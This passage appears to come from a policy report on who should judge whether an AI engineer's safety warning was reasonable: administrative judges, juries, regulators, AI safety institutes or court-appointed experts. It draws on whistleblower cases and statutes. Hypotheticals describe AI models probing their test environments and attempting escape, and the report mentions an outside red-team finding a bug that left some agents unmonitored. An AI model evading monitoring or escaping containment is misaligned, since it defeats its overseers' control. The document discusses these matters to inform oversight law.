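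The ALJ treated the "substance and reasoning" of the doctors' opinions as decisive, and did not count doctors or compare their qualifications any further. One of the employer's experts, Dr. Zaldivar, attributed the disease to untreated childhood asthma, but the ALJ found no sign that anyone had diagnosed asthma before Zaldivar did. The ALJ called the explanation of asthma from the employer's other expert, Dr. Basheda, well reasoned, but gave it little weight because Basheda had not adequately explained why years of coal dust could not have made the condition worse. The federal regulation covers a lung disease that dust substantially aggravated, even if something else caused it. The ALJ gave the miner's doctors more weight partly because they had answered the other side's arguments.

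An ALJ without medical training can make most of these checks, such as looking for an earlier asthma diagnosis or noticing that an expert has answered a different question from the legal one. In an AI case, an ALJ could similarly notice that the company's expert had tested a later version of the model, or had never addressed the log entries that worried the engineer.

However, the method favours experts who write thorough reports, and a thorough report can be wrong. The ALJ in Estudillo's case could also rely on a regulation for some of the science, because it had already established that asthma could count and that the disease can appear late and get worse. There is no regulation on how to interpret a model that probes its test environment. If the ALJ chooses badly, an appeal may not help. The Fourth Circuit judges left the weighing of conflicting medical opinions to the ALJ and refused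 to weigh the evidence again.

The black lung ALJ also had to answer a harder question than an ALJ in a retaliation case would. Estudillo had to show that dust more likely than not contributed to his disease, so the ALJ had to choose between the two pairs of doctors. An employee who reports a danger needs only a belief that a reasonable specialist could hold. An ALJ who thought the company's experts were 70 percent likely to be right about a model could still find that the engineer's concern was reasonable.

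### An airline pilot's report

In *Petitt v. Delta Air Lines*, an administrative law judge considered a specialist's safety concern under the airline workers' statute. Karlene Petitt was an experienced Delta pilot studying for a doctorate in aviation safety. In January 2016 she gave senior managers a long report on pilot fatigue, training and other problems, in which she questioned whether Delta was meeting federal standards for managing safety. Delta later sent her for a psychiatric evaluation, and the psychiatrist diagnosed bipolar disorder. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic, and later another doctor, disagreed, and she returned to flying.

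In December 2020 the ALJ ruled that Petitt's report was protected and that Delta had retaliated against her. The ALJ did not have to find that Delta's aircraft were unsafe to fly. Petitt could compare the airline's practices with published federal standards, so the ALJ could check her reasoning. An employee of an AI company could make a similar comparison using the company's safety framework, but only for dangers that the framework covers.

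A worker's belief can also be reasonable but concern a danger that the statute does not cover. The Labor Department's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* summarises a case under the Clean Air Act in which the board required a reasonable belief that the employer was emitting, or might emit, a pollutant into the ambient air. A worker with good grounds to fear fumes that stayed inside a building might therefore have no claim under that act, and the ALJ would not need expert testimony about the fumes to dismiss the complaint.

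### What reaches a jury

An employee who moved an AWPA claim to federal court could ask for a jury. It is less clear whether she could get one in California under SB 53 alone, because California juries generally decide claims for money, not requests for court orders, and SB 53 is vague about damages. She could add a claim under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's older whistleblower statute, which allows a suit for damages but covers only reports of suspected legal violations.

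A judge can dismiss the case before it reaches a jury. The company usually begins by arguing that the employee's complaint, even if true, does not describe a protected report. Courts have made this stage easier for employees in Sarbanes-Oxley cases, but vague complaints still fail. Crowell & Moring's *Third Circuit Upholds Reduced Pleading Requirements for SOX Whistleblowers* describes an employee who alleged that he had "raised questions" about how his company accounted for certain events. The court held that this did not show a reasonable belief that anyone had broken the law. Engineers often raise concerns as questions, out of politeness or real uncertainty, but they would do better to state what they believe and why.

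If the case survives, the two sides exchange evidence. The company can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial granted when no reasonable jury could decide for the other side. The judge also decides which experts the jury will hear. In federal court, the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether other specialists accept it. California judges also exclude opinions that rest on speculation.

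An expert who ran the model 200 times in a copy of the test environment and counted its escape attempts could probably satisfy these rules. An expert who argues from general principles that a more capable model will one day escape would have more difficulty, because nobody can give an error rate for predictions about events that have never happened. A judge might exclude that testimony as speculation.

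The employee's lawyer may be able to avoid asking an expert to predict whether the model would have escaped, because the jury only has to decide whether a specialist could reasonably have thought it might. The expert can instead testify about what competent people in the field take seriously and what they normally check. The employee can also tell the jury what she saw and why it worried her, because her reasons are part of the facts of the case. It is uncertain how far judges will accept this distinction in AI cases, and a company could object that the expert's testimony is an indirect way of introducing a prediction.

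The jurors hear instructions on the law before they deliberate. California's model instruction for section 1102.5 claims, number 4603, requires the employee to prove, among other things, that she had reasonable cause to believe her information disclosed a violation. The jurors do not have to find that a violation occurred. They answer yes-or-no questions on a form and give no reasons. In a California civil trial, nine of twelve jurors are enough for a verdict, while a federal jury normally has to be unanimous.

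### The helicopter assessment

In *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* (Sanchez, 2022), the Ninth Circuit appeals court divided this work between judge and jury. According to the opinion, Aaron Killgore was a program manager at an environmental consultancy that prepared reports for the Army Reserve. In 2017 his team had to assess a plan to land Blackhawk helicopters at twelve sites near Conroe, Texas. While researching the land, he learned that the Army had already been flying helicopter training missions there for more than ten years, with almost no record of the effects on soil, water or wildlife.

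The Army's project leader, Laura Caballero, told the team to leave the earlier flights out. She considered them irrelevant because the earlier helicopters had hovered and the new ones would land. She also wanted the assessment in three months, although the consultants told her that such work often took nine to eighteen months. Killgore said he told Caballero and his supervisor that the omission would violate federal environmental law. An outside consultant on the project, Melissa Russ, privately called it "unethical and probably illegal". On 22 June 2017 Caballero complained about Killgore at a meeting with the supervisor, who dismissed him that afternoon.

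The trial judge granted summary judgment to the company, reasoning that an environmental assessment covers future effects, so Killgore could not reasonably have believed that the law required it to cover past flights. The Ninth Circuit reversed. The trial judge had misread the law in Killgore's own field, since federal rules require an assessment to cover a project's effects together with those of past actions.

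The appeals judges could have stopped there, but they also ruled on who should decide whether Killgore's belief was reasonable. They held that this was, "at a minimum", a question for the jury. They relied on a 1977 California case, which held that reasonableness is a question of fact unless "there is no room for a reasonable difference of opinion". They pointed out that Russ and another member of the team had also wanted to mention the earlier flights. Russ's doubts softened when she saw how much the Army did to inform the public, but by then Killgore had lost his job.

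John White's case concerned standards for college courses at an Air Force base. He had to show that the Air Force's policy was so bad that no reasonable person could defend it, so evidence that reasonable people disagreed defeated his claim. Killgore only had to show that a jury could find his own belief reasonable, even if the Army's view was reasonable too, so room for reasonable disagreement allowed his claim to proceed. The standard Killgore faced would be much better for an AI employee.

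The company argued that no violation could occur until somebody signed the finished assessment, and that it had dismissed Killgore before then. The judges replied that this would let an employer escape liability by dismissing people just before the illegal act. An AI engineer who objects to an unlawful release before the release date could use the same reasoning. The judges also held that worry about a deadline is not protected in itself, but that Killgore's complaint was protected because he linked the deadline to missing evidence. An engineer who says that two weeks is too short for safety testing should therefore name the tests that the company will skip and the rule that requires them.

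Killgore's case also took a long time. He lost his job in June 2017, and in October 2022 the Ninth Circuit was still deciding whether a jury could hear his main claim.

### Written reasons or community judgment

Supporters of ALJs can argue above all that ALJs write decisions, so everyone can see which expert the ALJ believed and why. If a decision rests on a misunderstanding of how the model worked, the losing side can point to the error and appeal. Employees can read past decisions before they report a concern, and companies can learn which kinds of warning they have to tolerate. Over ten or twenty cases, the decisions could provide a practical idea of what a reasonable AI safety concern looks like, which neither SB 53 nor the AWPA does.

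Administrative law judges at the Department of Labor also have practice judging expert testimony. They may hear from opposing lung specialists one month and from pilots or nuclear engineers the next. Few will know much about AI, but they know how experts avoid questions. They can also admit evidence more freely than a judge in a jury trial, so an employee's only expert is less likely to be excluded before the hearing starts.

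The case for juries starts from the idea that reasonableness is a community standard. Juries already hear experts disagree and then decide whether a surgeon was careless or a car was safely designed. The public would also bear the harm if nobody acted on a correct AI warning. Jurors, as members of the public, are therefore well placed to decide whether someone who knew what the engineer knew could reasonably have spoken up.

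Jurors are also independent of the government, since they have no agency career to protect and serve only until the trial ends. An ALJ works for a department whose head the president can fire at will, and litigants have challenged the constitutional position of such judges. Jurors' independence could matter in an AI case because the government may be a customer of the company or may want its model released quickly.

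The main drawback of a jury is that it gives no reasons. If the jurors decide against the engineer, she may never learn whether they thought she should have checked the prompt, whether they distrusted her expert, or whether they were swayed by the fact that the model never broke out. A judge can tell them to ignore hindsight but can't check whether they did. Researchers have studied how well judges and jurors follow expert evidence, and neither group can assume it does better.

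The AWPA would let the employee choose between an ALJ and a jury if the department was slow to decide. An engineer with complicated logs and a careful expert might stay with the ALJ, but she might prefer a jury if the government had publicly backed the product she criticised. The arrangement is sensible, though it gives the choice to the employee alone. The company could ask for a jury only after she had moved the case to court.

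### Suits by technology workers

One pending case could put an AI safety concern before a California jury. On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, Kim joined in 2024 and reached a leadership position within months. He alleges that Musk wanted proper safety testing but that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed for the chatbot Grok. He also says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

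Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, which may explain why his complaint describes the danger in terms of lawbreaking. He alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction". If he relies on section 1102.5, he will have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe he was disclosing a violation.

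The *Killgore* opinion would help Kim, although a state court does not have to follow it. Killgore too had complained about something that was not yet finished. But he could point to a particular document and a particular federal rule, and a warning that a company will eventually break some law is much less definite. Kim's allegation about Musk could help here, because if the head of the company also thought the testing was necessary, xAI would have more difficulty arguing that no reasonable specialist could have worried about going without it.

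A suit by Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, is further along, but the rulings so far concern a different problem. Baig (2025), *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, demanded a jury trial against Meta, WhatsApp's owner, and several of its executives. Baig had first gone to the Department of Labor and moved to federal court when it issued no final decision within 180 days. He alleges that 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers took over 100,000 users' accounts a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*.

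A specialist might well have reason to believe that failures like these endangered users. But a magistrate judge dismissed Baig's suit in March 2026, leaving him free to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the securities regulator's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, and had not pleaded facts on the elements of securities or wire fraud. Gina Kim's *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (2026) adds that his cybersecurity reports did not relate to internal accounting controls.

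The ruling involved reasonable belief only in a narrow sense, since Sarbanes-Oxley requires a reasonable belief in one of the violations it lists. By these accounts, the ruling did not depend on whether Baig's technical assessment was sound. He was in much the same position as the worker who fears fumes that stay indoors. Meta has since asked the judge to end the case permanently. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports Meta's argument that the fourth version of the complaint repeats theories the court had rejected and still doesn't show that the managers responsible knew about Baig's protected reports.

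An employer's knowledge was also disputed in a case against the software company Salesforce. A federal judge rejected the Sarbanes-Oxley claim of an employee named Wirth, who had repeatedly warned that the company was about to announce a product that could not work as promised. In *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (2026), the employment lawyer Marsha Kazarosian argues that the court may have wrongly denied Wirth a trial, because Salesforce could have suspected that he was warning of fraud.

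Baig and Wirth had to present a technical problem as a kind of fraud because Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect warnings about technical failures as such. The AWPA would remove that difficulty for many AI workers by directly protecting reports of a substantial and specific danger. Employers would then have more reason to dispute the danger itself, and an ALJ or jury would have to hear expert witnesses on it.

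## Regulators and AI safety institutes as screeners

A regulator or an AI safety institute, unlike an administrative law judge or a jury, could review an engineer's concern while she still has her job and her colleagues are still testing the model. Two of the best-known institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started without the power to give companies orders.

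### What specialists with access can do

Suppose the engineer who saw a model probing the boundary of its test environment takes her logs to such a body. Its staff can read them without waiting for two opposing experts to explain them, and can notice a missing file and ask for it. If the company gives them access to the model, they can also measure how often it probes the boundary, whereas an ALJ would have that measurement only if one of the parties had paid for the experiment.

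Access matters as much as expertise. The engineer's best evidence may be an unreleased model that she cannot lawfully show to an outside expert, but officials could examine it under security rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early visits by outside specialists. In one, in March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed one of them, a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, in less than 24 hours.

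The second visit went less smoothly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much to analyse that they gave much of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both groups are private and came by agreement with OpenAI. A public body that also depended on a company's goodwill could learn less than a court, which can order the company to hand over documents.

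A public body can also compare reports from different companies. Suppose engineers at three laboratories send in similar logs. If all three use the same logging tool, a fault in the tool becomes a likely explanation, but if they use different tools, each report makes the others more credible. An administrative law judge who sees only one company's records would have trouble telling which was the case.

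Timing also matters, because a model could cause a catastrophe during training, or while only its developer is using it (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). A lawsuit that begins with a dismissal and ends years later would come too late to prevent this. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines the US government building the most powerful AI itself, and suggests an emergency channel modelled on the one that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, the intelligence channel cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

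### Gate, evidence or triage

A regulator or AI safety institute can screen concerns in three ways, and an argument for one may be a poor argument for another. It can act as a gate, so that an employee has no protection unless it approves her concern. It can provide evidence, in which case the administrative law judge or jury may hear what it found but still makes the decision. Or it can triage concerns, which determines only which ones officials will investigate.

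| Design | If the body accepts the concern | If the body rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The employee can bring a retaliation claim | She has no protection |
| Evidence | She can show the finding to the ALJ or jury | The company can show it to them, unless the law forbids this |
| Triage | Officials investigate | Officials do not investigate, and her claim is unaffected |

The best argument for having a public body screen concerns is its expertise. Specialists would decide the technical question once, and nobody would have to explain machine learning to a jury. If they approved an engineer's concern, both she and the company would know that the company could not later call her belief unreasonable, and the company might hesitate to dismiss her.

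But requiring officials to approve a concern before the employee is protected fits badly with how people report problems. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, though the true share may well be different because the sample leans towards famous cases and successful reports. Still, any employee who told her manager first would be unprotected until officials had approved her concern, and the manager could dismiss her in the meantime. SB 53 and the AWPA both protect internal reports from the moment the employee makes them.

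A gate also makes the screener's threshold far more important. Suppose 100 engineers each reasonably believe, and report, that there is a one-in-five chance of a serious accident. About 20 of the accidents will happen if nobody intervenes, but a screener who approves only dangers that are more likely than not will reject all 100 reports. Under a gate, all 100 engineers lose their protection, whereas under triage they keep it, although the screener has made a serious mistake about where to send investigators.

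### The proposals of 2026

Three sets of proposals from 2026 deal with how AI concerns should reach the authorities, and none of them includes a gate.

Beri and Baker recommend an AI whistleblower office that would receive and investigate reports and pay rewards. In the last of their ten recommendations, they suggest that the office could include an advice body to help people "determine whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred". They argue that breaches of AI rules may be hard to recognise, for example when someone has to judge whether a system is potentially high-risk before anybody has used it.

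The body's answer would be advice. Beri and Baker do not make it a condition of protection or discuss whether a court should hear about it. A favourable answer could still help an engineer in a later case, since it would suggest that she was sincere and that an informed outsider had thought her belief reasonable. Its value would depend on what she had told the body. If she had left out that her colleagues had instructed the model to look for weaknesses, the company's lawyer would certainly point that out.

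Such an office would also need a lot of staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2024, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift them, or two or three per employee each working day. An AI office would presumably receive far fewer reports, but each one that required assessing a model's behaviour would take more than a morning.

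Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose amendments to the AWPA but no screening body. They wrote their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, for two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. They would keep the reasonable-belief test and delete the words about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. They argue that these words double what the employee has to prove, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The deletion would also weaken the case for a technical screener. A specialist regulator could judge much better than a jury whether a company responded adequately to a danger, but without those words nobody would have to judge this in a retaliation case.

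Gitau and colleagues would also protect a worker who goes public after reporting through internal or official channels, if nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period. If a regulator declined to investigate the engineer's concern, she might therefore be better protected than before, because she could argue that she was now free to go to the press. Officials who thought she was mistaken would have good reason to explain their refusal carefully.

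Charnock and colleagues want independent specialist evaluators to work continuously inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own safety staff. One model is the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues consider four options for when evaluators find something serious: having no formal procedure, or reporting to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an independent body such as the company's board, or to the government. They recommend combining the last three as steps. The senior employee would hear first, the board would take serious or unresolved problems, and a government body would become involved only in exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety. At that last step, the evaluators could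 write a largely unredacted report for officials. Most of the triage would therefore happen before any official sees the concern. This procedure may be hard to establish while companies can still refuse to host evaluators, because the prospect of a report to the government could deter them.

Embedded evaluators work on site and would understand an engineer's logs, but she could lose her legal protection by reporting a concern to them. SB 53 and the AWPA protect reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, and an evaluator from a private organisation is probably neither. Evaluators may also lack protection for their own reports. Gitau and colleagues note that the AWPA covers a company's own employees and contractors, so a researcher employed by another organisation would fall outside it. They propose extending the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system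 under a written agreement.

Legal protection for reports to an AI safety institute depends on small differences in wording between statutes. SB 53 protects reports to a federal authority, and CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, seems to qualify as one. The AWPA refers to regulatory and law enforcement agencies, so an engineer who took her logs to CAISI might have to argue that it counts as a regulatory agency even though it has no regulatory powers.

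Naming an institute as an official recipient could solve that problem, but it can also change the test. In Britain, ministers maintain a list of "prescribed persons", bodies that can receive protected reports. A worker who reports to one of them must reasonably believe that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true, while a report to her employer only has to meet the usual "tends to show" test. If an AI safety institute were on such a list, the engineer could report to experts but would have to meet the stricter test.

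### Europe's reporting channel and scientific panel

The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online channel in November 2025 for people who suspect breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Gitau and colleagues describe this as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI.

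The AI Office uses the channel to decide which reports to pursue. A separate law, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, protects workers who report, and it has applied to reports about the AI Act since August 2026. To be protected, a worker must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when she reported it. National courts apply that test, and a decision by the AI Office not to pursue her report doesn't settle it.

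The directive covers breaches of law, so a warning of danger has to allege a breach. That is easier in Europe than in most of the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) to assess and reduce that risk. An engineer who believes her company is ignoring a serious danger can report the neglect as a breach. But if she works in San Francisco, she will probably have to rely on American law for protection, and neither SB 53 nor the AWPA names a foreign regulator as a recipient of reports.

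The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, who may not work for AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself, and ask for measures to reduce the risk. It has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026.

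"Reason to suspect" is a low threshold, which is appropriate for deciding whether to look more closely. The words "concrete" and "identifiable" are more demanding. Logs of a particular model testing its boundaries would be much more likely to satisfy them than a general argument that more capable models will one day escape. An employee has no right to put her concern before the panel, and an alert has no formal role in a retaliation claim, but her lawyer could offer one as evidence that independent specialists had come to share her suspicion.

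### Referrals by the Office of Special Counsel

For decades, the US government has triaged reports from its own employees through the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency separate from the appeals board, the MSPB. Under section 1213 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an employee can use this procedure if she reasonably believes that her information is evidence of wrongdoing or of a substantial and specific danger. The office then has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information discloses either one. Congress evidently expected some reasonable reports to fail this second test.

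The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *What Happens When an Employee Files a Disclosure Claim?* defines substantial likelihood as a "significant probability". Staff interview the employee by telephone and consider how strong, reliable and credible her information is. They look for first-hand observation or documents, and they cannot rely on speculation or unsupported second-hand information. A receptionist who only overheard two engineers would probably not meet this standard, even if her belief was reasonable.

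If the information passes, the Special Counsel sends all or part of it to the head of the agency concerned. The agency must investigate and report back within 60 days, unless the office agrees to a longer period. The employee then has 15 days to comment on the agency's report. The Special Counsel decides whether the findings appear reasonable, meaning credible, consistent and complete. The Special Counsel then sends the report and the comments to the president and the congressional committees that oversee the agency. If the agency misses its deadline, the office tells them so and sends them the original information.

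Even when everyone meets the deadlines, 105 days can pass between the disclosure and the agency's report, and an AI company could easily train and release a model in that time. Agencies sometimes miss their deadlines. FedAgent's *OSC Launches Website on Pending Whistleblower Cases* describes a public web page where the office lists, by agency, the referred cases with overdue reports.

The U.S. Office of Special Counsel refers very few disclosures. In fiscal 2025 it referred 27 out of 2,535, or less than 1.1 percent, according to a law firm's analysis cited in POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. Federal News Network's *Office of Special Counsel has ‘growing staffing concerns’ amid record caseload* reports 1,757 new disclosures the year before, so the number rose by about 44 percent. The office also handles other kinds of cases. Its *Annual Report to Congress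 for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 9,820 new cases in total, the most in its history, for a staff of about 123.

The 99 percent of employees whose disclosures weren't referred were not necessarily unreasonable. Some disclosures will have lacked documents or concerned matters outside the office's remit, and the office can pass others informally to an agency's inspector general. An overloaded office, or one whose leaders answer to the president, may also refer fewer than it should. If protection had depended on referral, almost every federal employee who made a disclosure that year would have gone unprotected.

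The process can work well for the few disclosures that get through. FedManager's *Hatch Act Cases Against Former Feds Resume* reports that the office sent 49 reports on disclosures to the president and Congress in fiscal 2025, up from 43. In one case the office highlighted, employees of the federal mine safety agency revealed that active mines in US Pacific territories were falsely designated as abandoned. The agency had thereby avoided legally required inspections.

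The office has a large gap as a model for AI because it is not a technical body. Its attorneys check whether a disclosure is credible and whether the agency's answer is complete, but they have no authority to investigate disclosures themselves. The accused agency investigates, and it chooses the investigators. At an AI company, the equivalent would be for the chief executive to investigate an engineer's concern and for government lawyers to review the result.

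Its anonymity rule would also need some thought. The office may not reveal an employee's identity without her consent unless it decides it must because of an imminent danger to public health or safety or an imminent crime. An engineer who warns that a model is about to escape is describing such a danger, so people with the most urgent warnings would have the weakest guarantee of anonymity.

### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

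At the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state, a body with technical expertise assessed a whistleblower's concerns while courts dealt with his retaliation claim. Hanford once made plutonium for nuclear weapons and still holds large amounts of radioactive waste in underground tanks. Bechtel was building a plant to turn the waste into glass. The whistleblower, Walter Tamosaitis, was an engineer with the subcontractor URS who managed research for the project.

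In the summer of 2010 Tamosaitis raised a series of technical problems, several of them about the system for mixing waste inside the plant's vessels. Poor mixing could let flammable gas build up or radioactive material settle in dangerous concentrations. EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has ‘Atmosphere Adverse’ to Safety* (2011) reports that he also questioned whether Bechtel had met a milestone that brought it a bonus of several million dollars. His employer took him off the project. His lawyer said he ended up in a basement cubicle with no meaningful work.

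On 16 July 2010, after his removal, Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites. The board employs engineers and can examine the sites, but it can only make recommendations. That December, in a recommendation on the mixing system, it concluded that the testing and analysis so far were not enough to show that the system would work properly at full scale. The board thus found that one of the main questions he had raised was still open, though it did not find that the plant would have an accident.

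A second recommendation followed in June 2011. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) found "a chilled atmosphere adverse to safety" and warned that the flawed safety culture had a substantial probability of jeopardising the plant's mission. The Department of Energy (2011), which owns the site, accepted the recommendation by the end of that month and in December sent the board a plan for carrying it out. The board did not close the recommendation until July 2019, when it concluded that the department had adequately addressed the underlying causes, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Hanford Waste Treatment Plant Safety Recommendation* (2019).

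Tamosaitis pursued his retaliation claim separately, first at the Department of Labor under the law that protects nuclear workers, then in federal court after a year had passed without a decision. The judge ruled against him without a trial. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived his claim against his employer, a URS subsidiary, and held that he had a right to a jury. The dispute was mainly about why he had lost his post and who was responsible. The company settled for $4.1 million in 2015, so no jury decided whether his concerns had been reasonable.

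The board published its view of the mixing system within about five months of Tamosaitis's letter, while the courts took more than four years to decide that a jury could hear his case. The board could also do something about the plant, which the courts could not. But screening by the board would not have helped Tamosaitis, because he had lost his post before he wrote to it and needed protection for what he had told his managers.

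The board's findings would have been good evidence for him at a trial. Specialists who looked at the same tests had also found them inadequate, which makes it hard to argue that no reasonable engineer could have thought so. But the findings came after his warning, so they could not show what he knew in June 2010.

### When the screener says no

The most serious objection to screening is that rejecting a report would make its author look unreasonable. The company's lawyer could tell the jury that the government's own specialists had looked at her warning and done nothing. Jurors might give that more weight than anything her own expert said. Even under triage, where the decision is not supposed to affect her claim, the lawyer would have a strong incentive to mention it.

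The weight a rejection deserves depends on what share of reasonable concerns the body accepts. Suppose that half of the 2,535 disclosures to the Office of Special Counsel were reasonable, and that all 27 referrals came from that half. Then 49.5 percent of the other 2,508 would still be reasonable, so a juror could learn almost nothing from a rejection. Suppose instead that an AI safety institute accepted 80 percent of reasonable concerns and only 10 percent of unreasonable ones. If half of all concerns were reasonable, only about 18 percent of the rejected ones would be. A rejection by a good screener would therefore be real evidence against the engineer, and a law that kept it from the jury would sacrifice some accuracy to encourage people to report.

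Congress has already made that choice for part of the Office of Special Counsel's work. A federal employee who alleges retaliation must usually complain to the office before she can go to the MSPB. She can go to the board once the office has closed her case, or after 120 days if it has not agreed to act for her. Unless she consents, section 1214 of the U.S. Code makes the office's written explanation for closing an investigation inadmissible and forbids anyone to cite the office's determination on whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that retaliation occurred. Section 1221 also forbids the board to consider the office's decision to end an investigation when it hears her case.

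The consent rule lets the employee use a helpful determination but prevents the agency from using a harmful one. An AI law could treat a safety institute's findings the same way, but it would need an express provision, because the federal rules concern retaliation complaints and section 1213 contains no such bar for a refusal to refer a disclosure. An employee might argue that the refusal amounts to ending an investigation, but the office does not investigate disclosures.

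Companies would object that a one-way rule is unfair, since the jury would hear the institute's finding only when it favoured the employee. They have a point, particularly if the institute never asked for their side. The law could require the institute to ask, and the company could still call its own experts to dispute the finding. A favourable finding also would not guarantee that the employee wins. The two employees in *Kulkarni* relied on internal findings in their favour and did not succeed.

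Under a one-way rule, jurors who know that the engineer could have shown them a favourable finding may take its absence as a sign that the institute rejected her concern. The judge could forbid any mention of the institute unless the engineer raises it first, or tell jurors that the institute investigates only a small share of the concerns it receives.

No rule of evidence can stop a manager from treating the institute's rejection of a concern as permission to dismiss the engineer who raised it, or stop a future employer from hearing about the rejection. The institute could reduce these risks by telling only the engineer. The Office of Special Counsel similarly writes to the employee when it declines to refer a disclosure, gives its reasons, and tells her which other offices might take it.

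## Neutral experts, inside and outside the court

A judge who wants help with an engineer's logs can ask specialists not chosen by either side to explain the technical evidence, and still decide whether the engineer's concern was reasonable. The judge does not have to rely on a government institute or on the witnesses each side pays.

One argument for court-appointed experts is that lawyers choose witnesses who support their side. Suppose 90 of 100 qualified specialists would call the engineer's logs routine and 10 would find them alarming. Her lawyer needs to find only one of the 10, and the company's lawyer only one of the 90, so the jury hears one witness on each side, as it would if the field were evenly split. A specialist whom the court picks has no client to please and can describe the whole field, including how good the minority's reasons are.

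Reisinger (1998) writes in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels* that trial judges have difficulty handling party experts whose science may be questionable or whose opinions may be for sale, and difficulty understanding the science well enough to decide which testimony to admit. A neutral expert could help with both problems, for example by telling the judge what particular log entries usually mean and how long a competent engineer would need to check them.

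### How a judge appoints an expert

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge appoint an expert, either at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. According to the text in Justia's *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses*, the judge may first order the parties to show cause why the court should not appoint one. The judge can ask the parties for nominations and can appoint anyone who consents, whether or not the parties agree on that person. The expert reports any findings to both sides, and either side can then question the expert under oath before trial, call them to testify, and cross-examine them.

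Under *Rule 706*, the parties in most civil cases pay the court-appointed expert in whatever proportions the judge sets. A dismissed engineer may not be able to afford half the bill, but the judge could order the company to pay all of it at first, then set the final split when the case ends. Both sides can still call their own experts, and the judge decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the neutral one. The rule's drafters worried that court-appointed experts might acquire an undeserved "aura of infallibility". Understanding Evidence's *Court-Appointed Experts* repeats this warning. Administrative law judges at the Department of Labor have a similar rule, which FindLaw's *Judge appointed experts* reproduces.

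Judges seldom use their power to appoint neutral experts. Joe Cecil, who studied the subject for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, told CancerNetwork that in 1990 his team found far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than actual appointments. Sidak (2013) still called such appointments rare in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, although a judge had just appointed Sidak as a neutral expert.

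### The breast implant panel

The fullest test of neutral experts came in lawsuits over silicone gel breast implants. Thousands of women alleged that the implants had caused diseases of the connective tissue and immune system. By October 1999, more than 27,000 of their cases had gone to a single federal judge, Sam Pointer in Alabama, who managed them before trial. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, describes what happened.

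One of the manufacturers had suggested a neutral panel in 1994. Pointer declined because he expected it to be expensive and thought the science was moving too fast. Two years later, other judges began looking for their own experts. The women's lawyers feared that a series of local panels would end their cases before any jury heard them, so they asked Pointer for a national one. The manufacturers now objected, which seemed to surprise Pointer.

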